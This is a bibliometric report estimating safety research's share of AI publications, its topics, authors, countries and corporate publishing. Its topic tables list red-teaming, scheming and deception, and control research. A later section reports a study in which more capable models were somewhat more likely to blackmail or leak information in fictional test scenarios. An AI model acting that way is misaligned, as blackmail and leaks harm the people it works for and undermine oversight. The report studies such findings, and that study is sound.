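Stanford HAI's keywords probably explain some of the difference too. In 2020, its share (9.0 percent) was well above Silva and Oduro's combined share for safety and ethics (5.1 percent), as expected for a category that also includes explainability. By 2025 the order had reversed, with Stanford HAI at 9.5 percent and Silva and Oduro at 12.4 percent. Silva and Oduro cover four conferences that Stanford HAI doesn't, but three of them are too large and general to be an obvious explanation. More likely, the keywords miss newer papers on topics such as jailbreaks or sparse autoencoders, which may never use an established term for responsible AI. If so, Stanford HAI's flat share hides some real growth.

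### How much of the rise comes from language models?

Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety, but not attacks on image classifiers. Safety's share could therefore rise because more researchers work on language models, even if they are no more interested in safety than before.

A simple formula separates the two effects:

share = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Here w is the fraction of all papers that are about language models, a is safety's share of those papers, and b is safety's share of the others.

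The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a is 12 percent, b is 0.2 percent, and neither ever changes. If w is 5 percent, safety's share of all papers is 0.8 percent:

0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.8%

If w then rises to 45 percent, safety's share becomes 5.5 percent:

0.45 × 12% + 0.55 × 0.2% = 5.5%

Safety's share of all AI publications has grown sevenfold because language-model papers now make up more of the total. Safety papers are more common among language-model papers than among the rest, but their share hasn't changed in either group.

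Measured values of w are available, but they vary with the method. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used a small language model to process the titles and abstracts of papers from 77 computer science conferences. By 2024, language models were the subject of around 20 percent of papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and of more than 60 percent at the main language-processing conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers from five conferences whose extracted keywords included the phrase "language model". They found fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. These counts are minimums, because a paper on language models may not have that phrase in its keywords.

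Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched about 250,000 papers from arXiv and leading conferences using a longer list of 90 terms. The list includes training methods, types of attack and names for the models, so it catches papers that a single phrase would miss.

If a and b stay fixed, safety's share can't grow by a larger factor than w does. Its growth is greatest when b is zero, since the share then equals w × a and grows by the same factor as w. So if safety's share grew by a larger factor than w, safety must also have become more common within at least one of the two groups.

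| Papers | Years | Language models' share (w) | w multiplied by | Safety's share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences | 2023 to 2025 | 7.8% to 18.8% | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| ICLR, from Kostikova and colleagues | 2022 to 2024 | 13% to 30% | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Four arXiv categories, from Kostikova and colleagues | 2022 to 2024 | 11% to 32% | 3.0 | 3.2 |

For the conferences, the last column uses the tracker's combined figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For arXiv, it uses the number of safety papers that a keyword search found (427 in 2022 and 2,191 in 2024) divided by the number of papers that Kostikova and colleagues collected from the main AI categories (52,642 in 2022 and 85,645 in 2024).

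At the conferences, safety grew considerably faster than language-model research. If b was 0.2 percent in both years, the ICLR row implies that safety's share of language-model papers (a) rose from about 6 percent in 2022 to 13.5 percent in 2024. Either the spread of language models or the greater interest in safety among people who study them would alone have raised safety's share of all papers from 1.0 to 1.9 percent. Together they raised it to 4.2 percent.

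On arXiv, by contrast, the spread of language models could account for almost the whole rise between 2022 and 2024.

This test is weakest in its measurement of w in the early years. Some of the 90 search terms, such as "commonsense reasoning", also match papers unrelated to language models, and these probably made up a larger share of the matches in 2022 than in later years. If so, the true w started lower and grew by a larger factor than the table shows. For language models to explain the entire rise at the conferences, about half of the 143 ICLR papers that matched in 2022 would have to be false matches. That is a large share, but nobody has ruled it out. Kostikova and colleagues report a steeper rise after a language model had checked the matches, nearly eightfold on arXiv between 2022 and early 2025.

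A survey of research on language models' limitations offers separate evidence that interest in safety grew among people who study these models. It found 14,648 papers that discuss the limitations in some depth. The number of these papers grew much faster than language-model research as a whole, and by early 2025 they made up over 30 percent of it. On arXiv, the topics that gained share included security risks and alignment. These papers are only a loose proxy for safety research, because the limitations also include poor reasoning and trouble with long texts, which are not safety problems under a narrow definition.

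Some of the language-model papers at machine learning conferences came from researchers who used to publish elsewhere. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active language-processing researchers published about 4 percent of their papers at general machine learning venues in 2015 and 31 percent in 2025. The share at language-processing conferences fell from about 80 to 63 percent. If these researchers took their safety papers with them, safety's share at NeurIPS or ICML could have grown without any additional safety research. Silva and Oduro still found a steep rise in a collection that includes both kinds of conference, where moving papers from one to the other doesn't change the total.

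The split rule for adversarial attacks can't explain that rise either. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and adversarial robustness together account for 549 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers. In the worst case, where all 549 appeared in 2025 and none should count, 733 safety papers would remain for that year, or 3.6 percent of the total, still more than seven times the share in 2020.

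### Does training on human preferences count?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest borderline case because it is both an alignment method and a routine part of building a chatbot. People compare a language model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

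A keyword search of arXiv for these methods found 25 papers in 2021, 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. Over the same period, RLHF became a standard step in making commercial language models.

The case for counting RLHF papers is that RLHF is the most widely used alignment method, and companies also use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Toner and Acharya treated reward learning as one of three core areas of technical safety before chatbots made it popular, and Roytburg and Miller include "human feedback" in their list of safety keywords. It would also be strange to drop the topic once industry had adopted it, because the measure would then exclude safety research that had succeeded.

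But much of this work has little to do with preventing harm. People also prefer answers that are better written, more useful or more accurate, so a company can use RLHF purely to improve its product. A cheaper method of preference training may help every developer equally, whatever they want their model to do. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that the number of reinforcement learning papers grew faster in 2024 and 2025, and suggested that research on both alignment and reasoning contributed to this. Training a model to solve harder mathematics problems is work on capabilities, even when the technique is closely related to RLHF.

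It is better to classify papers by purpose than by method. This would include a paper on using preferences to make a model more honest or less willing to help with an attack, but exclude one on getting higher scores for helpfulness. Silva and Oduro's second round does roughly this by removing papers in which safety is only a side note, which left 398 papers on alignment training. Keyword searches can't apply this rule because both kinds of paper use the same terms.

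On arXiv, safety's share of computer science papers rose 4.8-fold between 2022 and 2025, but the size of the rise depends heavily on whether papers on preference training count as safety. If that figure already includes all of these papers, removing them would reduce the rise to 2.9-fold. If it includes none, adding them all would increase the rise to 6.4-fold.

At the conferences, the rise persists even under harsh assumptions. If all 398 alignment training papers had appeared in 2025 and none counted as safety papers, safety's share would still have grown ninefold since 2020. Also excluding the 549 papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness, again assuming they all appeared in 2025, would leave 335 safety papers for that year, or 1.7 percent of the total. The share would then have grown 3.4-fold.

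## What do the added safety papers study, and who writes them?

Most of the added safety papers are about how language models work internally, how to attack and defend them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Few are mainly about catastrophic risks. Most of the added papers have no known link to a safety organisation. Output is growing much faster in China and India than in the United States.

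### Three topics make up most of the papers

Silva and Oduro assigned each of their 2,182 safety papers a main topic from a list of 19. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 percent of the papers. The tracker used 17 of those topics for its 2,328 safety papers, which come from fewer conferences but extend into 2026.

| Topic | What the papers are about | Silva and Oduro | Tracker |
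|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | Training a model to act as people intend | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Making a model withstand attacks | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to misuse | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
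| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing for harmful output, including biased answers | 91 (4.2%) | no such topic |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are really aiming for | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Auditing | Checks on a model, including by outsiders | 13 (0.6%) | no such topic |
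| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | Preventing damage even if a model is misaligned | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biorisk | AI that could help someone make a biological weapon | 1 (under 0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All others | Monitoring, multi-agent safety, agent foundations, policy and more | 105 (4.8%) | 166 (7.1%) |

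Silva and Oduro's two models agreed on the broad topic group for 85 percent of the papers they compared (κ = 0.83). The topic groups are therefore more reliable than the judgments of whether safety was more than a side note, for which κ was only 0.46.

Still, the boundaries between topics differ between the two studies. Silva and Oduro have over three times as many papers on red-teaming as on adversarial robustness, while the tracker has about the same number of each. Together, the two topics make up 25 percent of the papers in each study.

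### Few papers are mainly about catastrophic risks

Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 of Silva and Oduro's papers, or 1.3 percent. The tracker has 101 papers on these four topics, or 4.3 percent, mostly because it has five times as many on dangerous capabilities.

The tracker's two missing topics probably explain much of that difference, because they leave fewer topics for a paper that tests a model for bad behaviour. Silva and Oduro have 115 papers in their three evaluation topics, and moving about 40 of them to dangerous capabilities would close the gap.

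The tracker also includes papers from 2026, but the extra year is unlikely to explain the whole difference, even though dangerous-capability evaluations are a new topic that began with almost no papers. If these evaluations had been as rare in the tracker up to 2025 as in Silva and Oduro's collection, the tracker would have about 7 from those years. The other 48 would then make up nearly 5 percent of the 2026 safety papers, which would be a very sudden jump.

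Other classification schemes have no separate topic for such papers. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), for instance, lists detecting dangerous capabilities as an example of red-teaming.

Silva and Oduro found that few accepted papers are mainly about the catastrophic risks cited in the public case for the field. They conclude that these risks are almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed output, but their numbers don't support that broader claim, because papers on other topics may also address the risks. For example, an interpretability paper may be meant to help detect deception, and a paper on alignment training may be meant to prevent it. Researchers also do more work on these risks than the conference counts capture. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on evaluating capabilities, 13 on evaluating autonomy and 6 on knowledge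 of biological and chemical weapons.

Safety papers draw on a narrow range of evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent use automated metrics, 38 percent analyse a model's internals and 21 percent design attacks. About 1 percent study people, and 0.8 percent use evidence from deployed systems.

Of the safety abstracts, 11 percent mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts. Catastrophic risk and general references to "harmful content" did not count, so the other safety abstracts may still be about serious dangers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro classify most research on social bias as ethics, so low numbers for safety are likely. But even among the 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness, a topic that includes biased output, none treats race as a substantial subject.

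### Has safety research moved away from understanding models?

Silva and Oduro report that safety research shifted from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. Interpretability and monitoring fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while attacks, defences, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations together rose from 18 to 60 percent. The number of papers in each group gives a different impression from these shares.

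| | 2020 | 2025 | Papers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | 417 | 398 |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations | 6 | about 770 | about 760 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Oversight, multi-agent safety and policy | 3 | about 90 | about 85 |

Research on understanding models grew 22-fold, and its share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 2.1 percent. Its share fell only among safety papers, because other safety topics grew even faster. About as many agent foundations papers appeared in 2025 as in 2020, although Silva and Oduro describe the topic as having almost disappeared.

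In the tracker, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Both studies have only a few dozen safety papers for 2020, so a handful of classification decisions could change which topic ranks first. Silva and Oduro also count research on toy models as safety but put attacks on image classifiers under reliability, which favours interpretability in the early years. The evidence that safety research used to be mostly about understanding models is therefore weak, though the topic mix for recent years is based on far more papers.

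### Most of the growth comes from outside safety organisations

The tracker's makers also looked for links between safety papers and organisations that specialise in safety. They searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement of support or only a passing mention.

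In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 percent, excluding another 45 papers that could not be matched to a full text. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the 2026 share was also only about half the share for all earlier years combined, when about 450 of 1,330 papers with a full text, or one in three, had a link. Including 2026, the total was about 600 of roughly 2,300.

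The number of linked papers grew, but their share fell because researchers without a link increased their output faster. Those researchers wrote about 800 of the 2026 papers.

These counts are a lower bound because the search looked only for organisations on the list, and only in first-page affiliations and the beginning of the acknowledgements. The tracker's makers estimate that it missed around 10 percent of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to about 17 percent. It would be a bigger problem if the list lacked newer organisations, because the search would then miss more links in recent years and the counts would exaggerate the decline.

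The ranking of organisations depends on what counts as a contribution. MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). If we count every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often co-author papers that other organisations lead. The language model was also more likely to name a non-corporate organisation as the leader, which probably inflated Mila's count.

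Open Philanthropy is the most common charitable funder, credited in 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund is second, with 10.

### Companies and universities

Companies devote a somewhat larger share of their published generative AI research to safety than leading universities do, but the universities publish more safety papers. Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They searched the research database OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that contained terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to pick out the papers on safety and reliability.

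Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit among them by their share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This stops a company from getting full credit for a paper with dozens of authors, only one of whom works there.

| | Safety and reliability papers | All generative AI papers | Share |
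|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, adjusted for authorship | 255 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Universities, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 3,578 | 12.2% |
| Companies, unadjusted | 383 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Universities, unadjusted | 795 | 6,899 | 11.5% |

Strauss and colleagues report safety shares of 16 percent for companies and 12 percent for universities. Their adjusted breakdown lists totals of 1,272 and 3,140 papers, which would make the shares 20 and 14 percent, but those totals appear to leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 1,527 and 3,578, the totals the researchers use elsewhere, and shares close to those they report.

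The definition may overstate how much safety research the companies do, because it counts alignment research that makes a model functional and helpful as well as harmless. That can include research whose main purpose is a better product. But the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably missed some corporate research.

The companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while most of the research on ethics and bias comes from universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities' cover high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Corporate safety research is much more influential per paper, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities.

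Under a broad definition, the leading companies are different. ETO's top ten companies by number of safety articles from 2019 to 2024 include Microsoft (326), IBM (241) and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch (93), but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Carnegie Mellon published the most of any institution, with 646 articles, but that is only about 1 percent of the total.

### Countries

American authors still publish the most safety articles, but China and India have grown much faster. The next table uses ETO's totals and growth rates. The yearly numbers are estimates that assume even growth within each country.

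| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Estimate for 2019 | Estimate for 2024 | Part of its articles in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,500 | 2,500 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 460 | 2,100 | 14% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 65 | 1,000 | 4% |

On these estimates, China added about 1,700 articles a year between 2019 and 2024, while the United States and India each added about 1,000. Chinese safety articles are as likely as American ones to be among the most cited, but Indian ones are much less likely.

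Safety is a larger part of AI research in the United States than in China, and the most-cited articles follow the same pattern. For 2017 to 2022, ETO found that 58 percent of the most-cited safety articles had American authors and 20 percent had Chinese authors. Across all AI research, 36 percent of the most-cited articles had American authors and 31 percent had Chinese authors, according to ETO.

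### Why did the American share fall from 40 to 21 percent?

In three successive releases of ETO's data, the American share of safety articles fell by almost half, while China's stayed at 12 percent.

| Period | American share | Chinese share | American share of most-cited articles | Chinese share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
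| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Missing data could produce such a fall. An article without a known country still counts towards the total, as ETO explains, but may not count for any country. If such articles become more common, every country's share shrinks. The share among articles with a known country is:

share among known = measured share / (1 − share with no known country)

If 30 percent of articles had no known country, for example, an American share of 21 percent of all articles would be 30 percent of those with a known country.

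Many articles must have no country listed. The ten leading countries have about 31,800 of the roughly 56,000 articles. No other country has more than Japan's 931, so it would take at least 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan to account for the remaining 24,200. The actual remainder is larger, because an article with authors in two countries counts twice.

But missing data can't explain everything. If it affected the United States and China equally, the ratio of American to Chinese articles would have stayed the same, but it fell from 3.3 to 1.7.

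A rough test can distinguish slower American growth from changes in the data. Growth of 66 percent over five years is about 11 percent a year, so the American total should rise by about 11 percent when the six-year period moves forward one year.

| Change of period | American articles expected | Share expected | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 to 2018–2023 | 13,300 | 30% | 30% |
| 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 | 14,900 | 27% | 21% |

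The fall in the American share from 40 to 30 percent is consistent with American output growing by 11 percent while the worldwide total grew by half. The latest release is missing about 3,000 American articles, which account for 6 of the 9 percentage points lost in that release. Changes in the data therefore explain roughly a third of the 19-point fall. They could explain more, because missing affiliations may have made American growth look too slow, and some of the articles added to the worldwide total may be American articles with no country recorded.

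One likely cause is that OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, has lost author affiliations. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million journal articles. In the September 2025 version of OpenAlex, 95 percent of the records for 2023 named an author's institution, but the share dropped sharply for articles from 2024 on, eventually to 61 percent. A new version in November 2025 had affiliations for 1.3 million fewer articles, about 9 percent of those examined. Jahn suspects that some publishers do not share the data and that OpenAlex had technical problems.

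Affiliation data has also been incomplete for preprints. COMET (2026), a research metadata project, announced the first open affiliation data for all of arXiv only in February 2026.

These gaps would affect other countries too, but China's latest total is only about 8 percent below the total expected from its growth rate, compared with 21 percent for the United States. Some of the American shortfall may therefore come from ETO's corrections to authors' affiliations, in which case the earlier shares were too high.

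The percentage of American AI research that is about safety avoids much of this problem, because both the safety count and the total include only articles with a known American author. Semafor put this figure at 5 percent for 2017 to 2021, and the current data give 4.5 percent for 2019 to 2024. Americans still devote about as much of their AI research to safety, although they now write a smaller share of all safety articles.

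### Chinese research on advanced AI systems

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, and identified 11 research groups that wrote a substantial share of them. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), that edition counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

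The monthly number almost quadrupled in about two years under a much narrower definition than ETO's, so China's growth in ETO's data is unlikely to come only from older topics such as explainability. But single months vary, and researchers may post more papers around conference deadlines, so comparing full years would measure growth more reliably than the rise from 36 to 57 does. Concordia AI's counts also come without a total for all Chinese AI papers, so they can't show whether safety's share of that research rose.

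## How much safety research do paper counts miss or overstate?

Safety's share of papers can differ from its share of research effort if some papers take more effort than others, or if researchers publish safety work more or less readily than other work. Much safety research appears in places that the counts don't cover, which can make safety's share look too small. But AI companies keep much of their research on making models more capable secret, which makes the share look too large. At the leading companies, this secrecy probably distorts the share more than the uncounted safety work does, so safety likely makes up less of their research than of their publications.

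### Safety research outside the counts

Besides workshops, Silva and Oduro leave out journals, preprints, company reports and NeurIPS's separate track for datasets and benchmarks. That track matters because many safety researchers design tests for AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a critique of safety benchmarks, appeared there, so it isn't among the 580 safety papers Silva and Oduro found for 2024. The AI Safety Research Tracker probably leaves out that track too, since its paper totals nearly match theirs.

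These omissions lowered the 2025 share only if more than 6.4 percent of the omitted papers were about safety. Workshops on alignment easily exceed that percentage, but conferences also hold workshops on many other subjects.

Forum posts and company documents are harder to include because there is no obvious total to divide them by. Some safety researchers post results on forums such as LessWrong and never submit them to a conference. Companies publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. A system card may report many experiments, but counts of conference papers don't include it.

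Some safety results never become public. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because of concerns about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report covered in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Researchers said that Google DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's, Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

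### Capability research that stays secret

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold research that makes models more capable. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Fortune, 2026). The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

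An embargo only delays papers, so a count spanning several years would still include most of them. Research that a company never publishes leaves a bigger gap. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on powerful models that the two companies have not released. Outsiders cannot count the research behind such models.

Many smaller companies publish almost nothing. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, examined 317 AI "unicorns", which are private companies valued at over $1 billion. He found 2,077 papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, but more than half of the companies had none. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more such papers. Ioannidis did not count blog posts or technical reports. 许 (2026), who described the study in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*,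 reported that many companies prefer these to peer review, which can take months or years.

The unicorns' papers made up only about 0.1 percent of all AI papers published in 2025, so their secrecy hardly affects safety's share of papers worldwide. If they had written ten unpublished capability papers for every paper they published, counting those would raise the worldwide total by 1 percent and lower a safety share of 3 percent to 2.97 percent. Their secrecy could affect safety's share of effort much more, because studies vary widely in cost.

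### What three companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) tried to measure safety's share of research at individual companies. Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke then used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to yes or no, so ten titles with a 40 percent probability each would count as zero safety items rather than four.

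Finke estimated how the shares changed by fitting a separate curve for each company. Each curve shows the probability that a publication is about safety, which is assumed to change gradually over time, and consists of the connected straight segments that best fit the data. This smoothing is useful because OpenAI averaged only about six posts a year, so a single post could change one year's share by about 17 percentage points.

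Finke's chart of the estimated shares shows OpenAI's rising, DeepMind's rising slightly and Anthropic's falling, which Finke calls the biggest surprise in the data. The ranking of the companies is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

Finke also warns against comparing the companies' levels directly, because companies choose what to put on a front-page blog but list papers in an index more routinely. DeepMind's index is probably a better guide to how its researchers spend their time than the two blogs are for their companies. OpenAI also seems to be choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. Finke suggests that Anthropic's decline may simply reflect that people working on capabilities, including the coding tool Claude Code, have become more vocal.

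Readers of the forum version found other problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had missed and agreed to add. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers. Because of these problems, the study can't show whether Anthropic's researchers moved away from safety research.

One commenter made the more basic objection that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many of them still publish safety work. Finke had expected successful capability research to appear after about six months. If the commenter is right, safety's share of publications can be far higher than its share of research. For example, if a company completes 10 safety studies and 90 others, and publishes 8 of the safety studies but only 18 of the others, safety makes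 up 31 percent of its publications and 10 percent of its research.

The same reasoning applies to five large companies, where safety papers make up 16.7 percent of the total in Strauss and colleagues' authorship-adjusted counts, or about one for every five other papers. The next table shows what the real share would be if the companies published safety research more readily than their other research.

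| How readily companies publish safety research, compared with other research | Other studies for each safety study | Real safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5 | 17% |
| Twice as readily | 10 | 9% |
| Four times as readily | 20 | 5% |
| Ten times as readily | 50 | 2% |

Outsiders don't know which row is closest to the truth. Staff numbers also give a rough measure of effort. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* cites a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Safety's share of the research staff would be higher, because the 11,000 include people who do no research. Mentat also notes that the count has no clear definition of safety work.

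### Weighing papers by influence

Safety articles receive more citations than other AI articles. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A year earlier, ETO's averages for 2017 to 2022 were 33 and 16. Multiplying safety's share of articles by the ratio of these averages gives its share of citations, which is 4.7 percent for 2017 to 2022 (2.3% × 33 / 16) and 4.2 percent for 2018 to 2023 (2.4% × 28 / 16).

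A few highly cited papers can raise an average substantially, so the gap doesn't mean that a typical safety article is more influential. In the later data, the 45,000 safety articles average 12 more citations than AI articles overall, or 540,000 more in total. 54 articles with 10,000 citations each could account for that difference. Medians would better describe the typical article, but ETO reported averages.

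Where the articles appeared probably affects their citation counts too. ETO's total for AI includes many applied studies in specialised journals, which tend to attract fewer citations than papers at the main machine learning conferences. If safety articles appear at those conferences more often than AI articles overall, their average would be higher even if other researchers found them no more useful than other papers there.

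New articles have had little time to collect citations, so they lower the average in a field that has many of them. This may explain the drop from 33 to 28, since ETO saw an especially big jump in safety articles in 2023. For example, 33,000 older articles with 35 citations each and 12,000 new ones with 10 each would average 28. But a fast-growing field also produces more and more papers that cite its early work, which raises the older articles' citation counts. A fair comparison would match each safety article with other AI articles from the same year and the same journal or conference.

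### Does some safety research mainly improve capabilities?

Paper counts may also include work that does little for safety in particular. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. The forum post *Beware safety-washing* applies the term to companies' public image and warns that the practice can lead people to work for or fund harmful companies.

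In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested the charge on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring progress. They first combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. The score gives more weight to tests that separate the models well, and it captured 71 percent of the variation in their results. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical.

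| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
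| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a developer could raise them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues recommended judging safety research by whether it improves safety more than ordinary progress would.

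They gave three reasons why people mislabel capability research as safety research. Work by a well-known safety researcher tends to be seen as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and academics want grants. All three can inflate counts based on titles and abstracts, because authors choose how to describe their work.

The findings concern benchmarks, not papers, so they can't simply be used to halve safety's share. Benchmarks for preference-based alignment and scalable oversight did correlate closely with capability, and the matching topics make up 511 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers. If all of those papers were excluded, and they made up the same fraction of safety papers every year, the 2025 share would fall only from 6.4 to 4.9 percent. Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability, the largest topic, and found that resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with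 capability. Silva and Oduro also cite the critique as a reason for keeping general reliability research out of their safety class.

The main reply to the critique is that correlation doesn't show cause. In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by members of the team, one reader suggested that more capable models may score better because they are newer and their developers had more safety research to draw on. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on the models tested and may not last, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models won't solve. The summary describes the ideal safety technique as one that makes safety improve along with capability, so a high correlation can be a sign that earlier safety research succeeded.

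Later tests support part of the critique. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same concept, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. One score from the bias test BBQ tracked reasoning ability more closely than it tracked other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

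Evidence from tests of behaviour is more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they added newer models. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between developers. Developers' safety work may explain this difference, but the study can't establish the cause.

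Two other benchmarks suggest that capability alone doesn't produce safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between models' general capability and their tendency to act unsafely. It measured capability with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same site's ratings as a test of alignment, so researchers don't agree on what these ratings measure. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

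### Safety gains from ordinary research

Research can also make AI safer without anyone calling it safety research. A technique that helps a model follow long instructions may stop it from deleting the wrong files, and a more accurate medical model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. ETO's rules and the narrow definitions used for the conference counts both exclude such general improvements. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents.

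*SafeRBench* (2025), a test of models that reason step by step, found consistent safety gains in larger models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, but only up to a limit. One very large Qwen model often treated malicious requests as reasonable and gave answers that were easier to act on. More capable models also contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a technique that prevents accidents may still make deliberate misuse more harmful.
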